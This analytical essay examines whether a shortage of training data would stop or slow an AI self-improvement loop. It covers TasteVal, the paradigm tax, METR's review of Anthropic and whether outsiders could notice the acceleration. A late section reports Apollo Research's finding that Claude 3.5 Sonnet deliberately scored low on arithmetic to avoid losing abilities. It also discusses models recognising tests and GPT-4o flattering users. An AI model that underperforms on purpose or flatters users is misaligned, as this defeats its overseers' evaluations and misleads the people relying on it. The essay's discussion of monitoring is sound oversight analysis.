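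**For most tasks, people leave descriptions of the work but no record of how they did it.** A negotiator may leave only a memoir, for example, whereas programmers leave the code itself. Reed compares training a language model on such descriptions with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He points out that GitHub, the public code library, has no equivalent for raising a start-up's second large round of funding. To test this intuition, he asks how well AI would program if the internet had never existed, and guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human work to make up for its absence.

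His example of the card game Dominion is less convincing. He says that reading strategy advice has not made Claude good at the game. This supports his point about text, but Dominion has exact rules, so a model could learn it through self-play.

A stronger reply is that people can make the missing records. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI companies would have about 300 years of experience per job within four months. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and, at $5,000 each, cost $5 billion. Companies already spend more than that with data suppliers, roughly $7 billion a year, according to willdepue's *A Stargate for Data*.

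Reed accepts that an AI company could hire workers and record them, but says that progress would still be limited by how fast things can happen in the real economy. He adds that jobs may change as companies adopt AI, which would make old recordings less useful. Recordings also miss much of what an expert is thinking. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether gathering this experience would take months or many years.

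Better sample efficiency can't help where there is no data, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data than today's models still needs some. willdepue makes this point about undocumented procedures and knowledge that exists only in people's heads.

An AI system that learns efficiently could start work with no data and collect what it needs on the job, as a new employee does. Davidson expects self-improving AI systems to invent such a learner inside a data centre, but a learning method developed on digital tasks might not work on other kinds of task.

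Davidson's answer relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network that AlphaZero trained for chess can't play Go well. Yet the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, trained networks that mastered chess, Go and shogi. The Transformer, which researchers designed for language, also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone did physics or accounting, but people can learn both.

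These examples are good evidence that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks, but they don't all show that a transferred algorithm needs little new data. Silver and colleagues had to generate 21 million games of Go and 24 million of shogi. Chess, Go and shogi also have exact rules and clear results, and a system can practise them using only computing time. Most real tasks lack these advantages. Transformers likewise need large new data sets for images or robots. Human learning is the only one of Davidson's examples that is both widely applicable and efficient. It shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not how to find one.

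Reed doubts that AI systems could find a better learning algorithm in isolation. To tell which of two algorithms is better, they would need to test both on a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. Davidson replies that digital tasks already vary enormously. Researchers could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. An algorithm that learned all of these quickly could probably learn many office jobs too. AI companies could also test it on a few real-world tasks, so their systems need not be as isolated as Reed's argument assumes. Extending this approach to physical work would be harder, because trials are slow and mistakes can cause lasting damage.

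**Some data does not exist until people act.** Reed notes that simulated tests can be wrong. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted for a set of programming problems.

Reed's more original argument draws on the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. People reveal what they want through millions of separate market decisions, and until they make those decisions, nobody has the information. An AI company can't collect it in advance, and even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

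This argument is strong for tasks like launching a product or winning an election, but much weaker for tasks that don't depend on what people want. For example, whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease is a fact about biology. The answer already exists, although researchers may need years of trials to discover it, for the reasons in the previous section.

Companies run by people also can't know how customers will respond to something new. They make a guess, release the product and adjust. An AI system would have the same problem, but it might guess better and adjust faster. It could learn quickly online, as Cursor's autocomplete model did. It would learn more slowly if it sold factory equipment, because it might have only a few dozen customers, each of whom takes a year to decide.

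## Would a shortage of data stop accelerating self-improvement, or only slow it?

AI companies have an advantage in automating AI research that they lack with most other jobs, because the work happens on their own computers. If a model is bad at some research task, staff can watch it fail, write demonstrations, build a practice environment and see whether the next version does better. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to do more and more of this themselves, by thinking at length to produce good demonstrations and writing tests and rubrics. Human experts could also help as long as they had something to add.

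Code, logs and test results cover much of the routine work, but research judgement leaves few records. Logs show which experiments a team ran, but rarely which ones it considered and dropped, or why. The biggest decisions are also infrequent. If a company has 1,000 researchers who each choose a new direction twice a year, that makes 2,000 choices a year, and the company will almost never find out how the alternatives would have turned out. By comparison, a model could need 100,000 attempts to learn a much simpler habit in the key-and-hammer puzzle described earlier.

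### Learning to choose experiments

Smaller research decisions are much easier to study. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments for a given problem. It used eight new AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described an experiment, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single processor and reported the results. The tested model then designed the next experiment, and this continued for up to 40 hours of processor time. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding model and the same limit on processor time, and the best human attempt became the standard.

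The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the expert. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

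Progress looks slower when measured by the final score. The models' improvement over a simple starting solution, relative to the expert's improvement, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right. If an expert's score hardly rises in the second half of a run, a model that is only slightly better may reach the same score in half the time. So the three-month figure is a good measure of savings in computing, but not of how fast the results are improving.

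To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature. It found that all of them used existing techniques, sometimes combined or modified. It also found no new technique among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

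The models relied heavily on having a clear score. In four tasks, the researchers hid how they would score the solutions, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop is uncertain with so few tasks, and the experts never tried the tasks with hidden scoring, but it fits the models' weak results on the TASTE benchmark, described earlier. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

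A shortage of data need not hold back this kind of judgement for long, because every experiment produces a new record of a choice and its result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the processor, so 100,000 attempts would cost about $28 million, which a leading laboratory could easily afford. But the tasks use small models, usually take less than ten minutes to score, and don't include choosing which problem to work on. Records of good decisions about whole research programmes, or about methods whose benefits only appear in a full-scale model, would therefore remain scarce.

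### The paradigm tax

Even excellent records of today's research would go out of date if AI systems changed how research is done. Davidson calls this problem the paradigm tax. Today's models learned most of what they know about the Transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. They would have learned far less from the original paper alone. If AI systems invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for it. They might then be worse than people at research with the new design, even if they were as good as people at research with older methods.

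The obvious remedy is for the AI systems to write up each invention and train their successors on the result. Davidson thinks a few papers would do little for a system that learns inefficiently. Such a system would need a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and worked problems, which would take a lot of computing to produce. Models also often learn less well from text written by AI systems than from text written by people.

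Suppose a new training method would double the pace of research if AI systems knew it as well as the old one, but at first they work only 60% as well with it. A company should still adopt it, because the pace would rise by 20%, though most of the benefit would come only once the systems had learned to use it. If they worked only 40% as well with it, the pace would initially fall by 20%, and the company might reject a method that would have been worth adopting.

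The tax would disappear once AI systems could learn a new method from about as little material as a person needs. They might eventually be better at this than people. Forethought's newsletter version of the article points out that no human researcher can have ten years' experience of a technique invented last month, but thousands of copies of an AI system could practise it at once.

One reader of the newsletter objected that good research judgement may itself depend on learning from few examples, because the field keeps moving. If so, AI systems would need to learn from about as few examples as humans do before their progress could start to accelerate, and the need for data would delay the start of the acceleration as well as slow its early stages. Davidson thinks AI systems could match human researchers overall while still learning less efficiently, because they would be faster, more numerous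 and better read. Where data is scarce, they could manage by checking their work constantly and thinking for a long time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems, and leaves the question for a later essay.

TasteVal gives Davidson some support, since Opus 5.5 outperformed experts at choosing experiments even though models still need far more training data than people. But its tasks drew on methods that people have written about at length, so the paradigm tax hardly applied.

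### What different delays would do to the pace

Davidson argues that the paradigm tax, like the human-quality ceiling, should slow every step by about the same proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the last.

The table tests this argument with invented numbers. Without a shortage of data, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The other rows show the same process with different kinds of delay. All figures are in months.

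| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | First ten steps | All steps, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 39 | 40 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 58 | 60 |
| Steps take 1.2 times as long, then 1.44, growing by a fifth each time | 14.4 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 74 | 90 |
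| Steps take 1.5 times as long, then 2.25, growing by half each time | 18 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 21.9 | 27.9 | 226 | No limit |
| No step can take less than 3 months | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 | 48 | No limit |

The total of 40 months is 12 / (1 − 0.7). A constant delay factor of 1.5 lengthens every step by half, so the total becomes 60 months. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds if the delay factor stays constant or grows slowly. In this example, the steps keep getting shorter as long as the factor grows by less than 43% per step, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Growth of 20% per step more than doubles the total time, but progress still accelerates. With growth of 50%, the steps get longer and progress slows down.

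A minimum time of three months per step changes nothing for the first four steps, but every later step then takes three months. This process stays ahead of the one with the constant 50% delay until the fourteenth step, after about five years. So for several years, a fixed minimum could be the less serious obstacle, even though it prevents the runaway that the constant delay permits.

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has worked out what a minimum like this implies in general. He uses "generation time" to mean how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes. AI capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computing speed doubles after two years, and each doubling halves the time to the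 next, the steps take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, and add up to four years. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero too slowly, so their total has no limit.

If generation time has a minimum, growth eventually depends on how much each turn of the loop achieves. Growth becomes linear if each turn adds the same amount of capability, and exponential at a steady rate if each turn multiplies capability by the same factor. If each turn in the last row of the table doubles capability, it doubles in the first year and later grows 16-fold a year. Growth could still speed up if each turn brought a larger percentage gain than the last, but capability could not become infinite by a fixed date.

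Ord thinks a minimum time for each round of improvement is likely, though his reasons are not specifically about data. AI systems can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but these quick changes affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He also warns that steady progress could be dangerous if it were fast enough. A process that completed ten years of ordinary AI research every year would leave little time to respond, even if it never accelerated again.

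### Which pattern do real data needs follow?

The answer depends mainly on where the data comes from. If AI systems produce their own examples by writing and running code, better systems should also produce data faster. The delay would then stay roughly in proportion to the rest of the work, as Davidson assumes. This seems the most likely pattern for programming and small machine-learning experiments.

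Data that depends on people or physical processes is more likely to set a minimum time. This minimum can be short or long. For example, collecting a million human choices in small batches would take about three weeks by the estimate given earlier, while an advanced chip spends three months in the factory. A minimum applies only if the loop has to wait for that data. An AI company could, for instance, train several generations of software between two generations of chips.

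The delay would grow with each step if better work became steadily harder to judge. The newsletter version considers the possibility that data gradually becomes harder to improve as it approaches the best that human experts can supply. Today's rate of progress would then already include a growing delay. If the difficulty stopped growing once AI systems passed that level, progress would accelerate more than current trends suggest. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at that level is more likely. Both scenarios assume that the difficulty stops growing, which is doubtful for research directions.

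Davidson expects the slowdowns to be fairly small, and would be surprised if they made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is his judgement rather than the result of a calculation, and it excludes any delay before the explosion begins. He thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research if reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks.

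Reed expects a much longer delay. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, including coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. In his view, small setbacks in collecting and learning to use the data for these skills would add up to several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would probably be especially bad at inventing new paradigms. None of the models' solutions in TasteVal contained a new technique, but this is weak evidence for his view because none of the experts' solutions did either. Some of Reed's examples, such as producing chips, are not part of a software intelligence explosion, which by definition relies on existing hardware.

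Patel argues that better data has driven most recent progress, with hundreds of experts contributing to each skill. As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, but it can't copy training techniques that way. If secret techniques mattered more than data, Patel reasons, competitors would take longer to catch up. The inference is reasonable, though competitors may also catch up by hiring staff, reading published research or discovering the same techniques themselves.

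If Patel is right, this affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Davidson acknowledges that many of them, including his own, extrapolate past gains in software efficiency, and that much of those gains may have come from better data. If such data becomes harder to get once AI systems take over the research, progress will be slower than they predict. But that alone would not make each step slower than the one before.

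Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but thinks friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. His first reason, which concerns data and verifiers, is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many improvements work together without damaging anything else. A lower loss in pretraining, for example, doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. TasteVal doesn't contradict this, because each of its tasks has a single score.

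His second reason is that adding more agents brings less and less benefit. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes the limit. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of the work can be divided, even 10,000 agents can't make it ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. Lambert also doubts that anyone could direct thousands of similar agents at one problem. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, described earlier, suggests that he was too pessimistic, at least in mathematics. AI research differs because agents have to wait for experiments. Lambert's third reason is that people will keep control of how companies use billions of dollars' worth of computing. Most of the friction he describes would remain even if data were plentiful.

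### How much of the dispute is about computing power?

The usual case for a software intelligence explosion compares two growth rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and that it was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it. If AI systems did the research, more efficient software would let a company run more of them on the same processors, which would speed up the next improvement. The two main obstacles the paper examined were limited computing for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. It suggested that better software could ease both.

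Neither obstacle is a shortage of data, and with a fixed amount of computing a company couldn't train on much larger collections anyway. The problem described earlier, that some techniques help only in larger training runs, isn't a shortage of data either. Davidson says that progress might be half as fast if the size of training runs stayed constant. That would halve r, a measure of how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. An r of 1.6, for example, would fall to 0.8, and progress would stop accelerating however much data the company had.

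Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for computing-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. The disagreement is largely about how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Davidson roughly estimates that when AI systems first match human researchers, they might increase the thinking devoted to research tenfold. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computing for the other half, software would improve about 3 times as fast (10^0.5). If thinking accounts for only a third, software would improve about 2.2 times as fast (10^(1/3)).

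*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both data and computing in one model. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It estimates that progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. In the model, a lack of good data could weaken the self-improvement loop by making better algorithms less useful for raising capability.

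They cite the attempt by Ho and colleagues to split up past gains as a reason to expect that data won't become a bottleneck, but the result of that attempt is fragile, as described earlier. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better research judgement could relieve a shortage of computing, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. A TasteVal multiplier of 2.3 is equivalent to hardware 2.3 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues and found that progress could sustain its own acceleration under most of the assumptions they considered. But this required AI systems to direct every experiment, with no research money going to people. If a third of the spending still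 went to human researchers, self-sustaining acceleration became much less likely, and it was impossible once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research might become automated. This raised the estimated chance that improving judgement alone would produce faster and faster progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results simple extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculation assumes that models improve as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but choosing problems is the part of research for which training data is hardest to get.

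### How quickly could AI learn other work?

An acceleration in AI research would not automatically spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help them do other valuable work. Accelerating self-improvement needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could therefore get better at AI research at an increasing rate while their ability to manage a factory improved slowly for lack of data.

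Davidson expects this gap to close quickly. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI systems would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. This depends on much better sample efficiency, which he thinks could come from several directions:

- Better training algorithms might let models learn more from each example. Davidson is unsure that this would be enough by itself.
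- In-context learning might become flexible enough for a model to learn a job while doing it. He thinks this would require models to store what they learn in an internal form richer than words.
- AI systems might turn a small amount of real data into a much larger amount of useful practice.
- Automated researchers might find an approach quite different from today's neural networks.

The next requirement is data about the work itself. Davidson calculated that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in a job. If a new employee takes three years to become good at the job, the recordings would contain about 100 times as much experience as one person needs. That could be plenty for a system that learns nearly as efficiently as a person, but it would not be enough for one like today's driving systems, which Patel estimates needed at least 1,000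 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive.

Many short recordings also differ from a few long ones with the same total length. If a building project takes two years, none of the 1,000 recordings would cover a whole project. They would show engineers making decisions, but often not whether those decisions worked. Davidson expects AI systems to learn skills unique to a single position more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

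Companies may also refuse to let anyone record their work. A manufacturer's advantage may lie in knowledge that its competitors lack, and an AI system trained on that knowledge could make it available to all of them. Davidson replies that AI companies could pay more for the data than it would ever earn its owner, because they could use it across the whole economy. He finds it more convincing that a company could have an AI system trained for its exclusive use. The company would keep its advantage, but AI systems would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data.

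A high price might not persuade companies to sell their data if each hopes to be the last to sell. The newsletter version gives an example with three sandwich companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company now owns the only missing data and can demand $4 of that. The first two are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. A deal among all three isn't stable either unless they can commit to sharing the $9, because at least one will get $3 or less and could do better by holding out for $4. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is. He thinks that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will find it hard to hold out.

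Owners of valuable data may therefore have more bargaining power than they realise, as Reed also argues. Employees might resist recording work that an AI system will take over. Legal limits on using customers' data could also cause delays. But companies already let cloud providers store sensitive information, and an AI company could train a model without the data leaving its owner's computers.

Even willing workers can't record everything they know. A technician may recognise a failing machine by its sound without being able to explain how. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and answering the AI system's questions. He suspects the project would need months of recordings to start, and the first attempt would fail because nobody would yet know how to use this kind of data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds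 RL environments, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire, even for a digital skill such as tricking AI models into following hidden instructions. In his experience, companies that build environments too quickly produce "slop".

Each failed attempt adds delay. Suppose each attempt takes four months of recording and two months of training and testing. If the third is the first to succeed, the job takes 18 months. More efficient learning might make the first attempt succeed, and faster computers might cut the testing to a few days. Neither would shorten the recording if the task itself takes four months, as growing a crop often does.

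Using AI systems at work would also produce more data and more money to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second feedback loop, in which more capable systems raise output and the extra output pays for more computing and data. They expect it to be slower than the loop inside AI research. This second loop could still help AI systems learn new jobs, because a system good enough to employ can collect its own experience, as the fleet of phone-packaging robots did.

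## Would people be able to see self-improvement happening?

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion place it inside data centres, so the public would learn of it late or not at all. Reed expects progress to be much easier to see, because he thinks AI systems can only learn most skills by working in the wider economy. He considers this very good news. If he is right, thousands of businesses would have to see AI systems learning before those systems could become better than people at everything.

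That conclusion needs three premises:

1. AI systems can't improve much without data from outside the data centre.
2. Gathering the data leaves traces, or takes long enough for people to notice.
3. Somebody who is able to act notices the traces and understands what they mean.

Most of the dispute about data is over whether AI systems need it. But even if they do, people might not notice a company gathering it, or might notice and draw the wrong conclusion.

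### What would there be to see?

| Trace | Who can see it | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of experts | The experts, recruiters and anyone who reads the job advertisements | Which skills improve, and when |
| Contracts for data and RL environments | The supplier, and sometimes journalists | Whether the data works |
| Robot fleets | People on site, robot makers, and officials where a fleet needs a permit | What a model will later learn from the records |
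| Orders for laboratory work | Equipment makers and contract laboratories | What the experiments are for |
| Product releases | Everyone | How much better the unreleased models are |

Hardly anyone outside the company sees more than one row of this table. A supplier knows about its own contract but not its competitors', and an accountant who prepares a contract review for a model to copy doesn't know how well the model did afterwards. Journalists found out that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments, but they couldn't tell from that figure what its models would learn. Outsiders learn even less about the environments that AI companies build themselves.

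Counting large training runs would not be enough to show whether AI systems are improving themselves. Transformer cites research finding that most of the computing power AI companies use for research and development goes into producing data and running internal experiments rather than final training runs.

Self-improvement is hardest to hide when it requires physical work. Forethought estimates that fitting new chip technology into existing factories takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. Self-improvement that relied on better chips would involve companies in several countries, probably including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so several governments could notice it. But a software intelligence explosion would not require new chip technology or new factories.

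### Four ways to improve without being noticed

A company could gather data years before it needed it. In the earlier example of the laboratory robot, a thousand robots would have to explore for nearly four years to be ready for any task. People would notice the robots and know that the company was collecting data, but they would have no way of knowing if its AI systems started to learn from that data quickly three years later. The premise that somebody understands the traces would then be false. A company could also buy records that a manufacturer already had, and the only trace would be a contract.

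This method would not stay hidden forever, because new technology would eventually require the robots to gather more data. This second round of data gathering would at least show that the first had produced results.

AI systems don't need outside data to improve at tasks where a computer can check the answer. The public heard about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem because OpenAI chose to publish it. Forethought thinks AI companies can also generate all the data they need to automate their own software research. That may be too optimistic for research judgement, but AI systems could practise choosing small experiments cheaply and in private. By the estimate given earlier, 100,000 attempts at TasteVal's research tasks would cost about $28 million, which is 0.15% of what OpenAI projected it would spend on computing for research and development in 2026. An electricity company can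 measure how much power a data centre uses, but not whether the processors are being used to serve customers or to practise AI research.

A system can learn some dangerous skills this way. For instance, a model can test whether an attack on a piece of software works by running it against a copy on its own computer.

Ordinary use can supply a lot of outside data. If a billion people each made one request a day, and only 1% of the answers got a clear reaction, such as a correction or an accepted edit, the company would collect 10 million judgements a day. That is 500 times as many as the 20,000 choices that DeepMind's most efficient method needed. The premise that gathering data leaves visible traces fails here, because collecting the data looks exactly like running the service. In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,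 says that Google is exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training.

Users may still find out that a company has permission to learn from them. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer users' chats unless they opted out. Such an announcement is weak public evidence of self-improvement because it doesn't show how much the chats will help. The results of training are easier to see than the data, because the same people go on to use the updated model. Users noticed, for example, when GPT-4o began to flatter them.

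Companies with access to the logs are better placed to notice. Transformer reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training their models on Claude's answers. But a company is much more likely to look for competitors learning from its product than to publicise what it learns from its own users.

The most worrying possibility is that AI systems inside a data centre first invent a much more efficient way to learn. They would still need some outside data for other jobs, but perhaps too little for anyone to notice, so the premise about traces fails again. Davidson's plan to record people at work in 1,000 occupations, described earlier, would cost about $5 billion. A system that learned as efficiently as a person might need only three years of experience in each job, which ten people could record in four months. That would cut the cost to $50 million, less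 than 1% of what AI companies already spend with data suppliers each year.

The wait for results would then protect people only where the work itself is slow. No learner can find out in a week how a two-year building project turned out. But much office work gives results within days or weeks. The most important invention would also have happened before outsiders had anything to observe.

The argument that people would see self-improvement happening is therefore strongest for physical skills, but only as long as AI systems need a lot of practice to learn them. It is weakest for AI research, where self-improvement would begin.

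### Inputs, gains and explanations

The claim that self-improvement would be visible can mean that outsiders would see what goes into it, see models getting better, or understand why they are getting better. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how different these are, because METR's staff saw far more than outsiders normally do.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on the computing used for training, staff numbers, test scores and the company's own use of AI. But they didn't see all the inputs. They had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway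 through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Someone who looked only at released models could have missed this acceleration. Mowshowitz says that the public scores alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in pace before or after. The acceleration became clear once METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

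The estimate also came late. METR published it in November 2026, 13 months after the point from which it measures the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about two years of ordinary progress before the public had an independent estimate. Much faster self-improvement could be over before an assessment like this one was finished.

The causes of the acceleration are even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, but its estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of it is a guess. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. So publishing everything would let more people examine the question but might not settle it.

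*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. This counts against the idea that a data bottleneck is already slowing AI research at a leading company. It is weaker evidence about work outside AI research, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

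### Why the gains are getting harder to measure

The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update for METR describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". In April, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

One difficulty is that timing people on long tasks is expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks of 27 hours each and pays two skilled people $100 an hour each to do every task. That takes 2,700 hours and costs $270,000. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be ten times as long a year later. The same test would then cost $2.7 million, and each person would need nearly seven working weeks for a single task, by which time the models would have improved again. Evaluators can estimate how long a task would take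 instead of timing people, but this adds another source of error.

Older tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR noted that this is increasingly happening to the benchmarks Anthropic uses. The obvious replacements are open-ended tasks, which need a human judge. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's new tests, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such a test can show that a model is still weak, but it will be less useful for tracking a model that has become better than the judges.

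Counting what AI systems produce is an even poorer guide. In the discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, one contributor considers a simple case where a researcher spends half their time on things other than coding. If the research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the output of useful code. A company could produce much more code than that by testing many more ideas, and still find good ones no more often than before.

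Models may also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Leading models have become far more capable since, so they are probably better at this too.

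A model's ability to recognise a test matters more if the model has a reason to do badly in it. In 2024, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet discover that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The result shows that a low score can be misleading, but not that models hide their abilities in ordinary testing, because the researchers had built the situation to bring out this behaviour. A company's internal data from training might help here, since a model that does its best during training but not in tests would score higher in training.

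### What do AI companies report?

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with a section on automated research. The February 2026 report relied heavily on material the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because few people had answered, the questions were crude, and its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

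The public version of the next report, from August, described a substantial speed-up in Anthropic's research thanks to AI, though one still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report would have had no reason to suspect that the estimate was so close to two.

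Anthropic uses an acceleration threshold as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders need the underlying numbers to judge whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

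Other companies have begun to release figures too. Naam's comparison of data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts shows that publishing figures on internal use can also correct overly dramatic predictions.

In late November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

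Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because details of a method that speeds up research could help its competitors speed up too, which would make the problem worse. But Byrne's proposal largely addresses the concern if the committee can keep the details secret and has someone who can interpret the evidence.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies invite it back.

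### Should companies have to report more?

AI policy is focusing more on internal deployment, which means a company's use of its own models, whether or not it releases them. Reed thinks this focus may be misplaced. If progress depends on data from the wider economy, he would pay more attention to the businesses and governments that own that data.

That kind of progress would be harder to see if AI companies took over whole industries, one at a time, to get the data they need, which he thinks may happen. An AI company that ran its own accounting firm would not have to buy recordings or persuade other firms to share their files. Its clients would receive their accounts as usual and might learn little about how fast the AI system was improving.

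Reed's argument also leaves good reasons to watch how AI companies use their systems internally. It concerns AI that is better than people at everything, but a system could do a lot of harm with a few skills it had practised inside the company. Records of internal use may be the only warning if he is wrong about how quickly AI systems could become efficient learners, and asking for them would be a fairly small burden if he is right.

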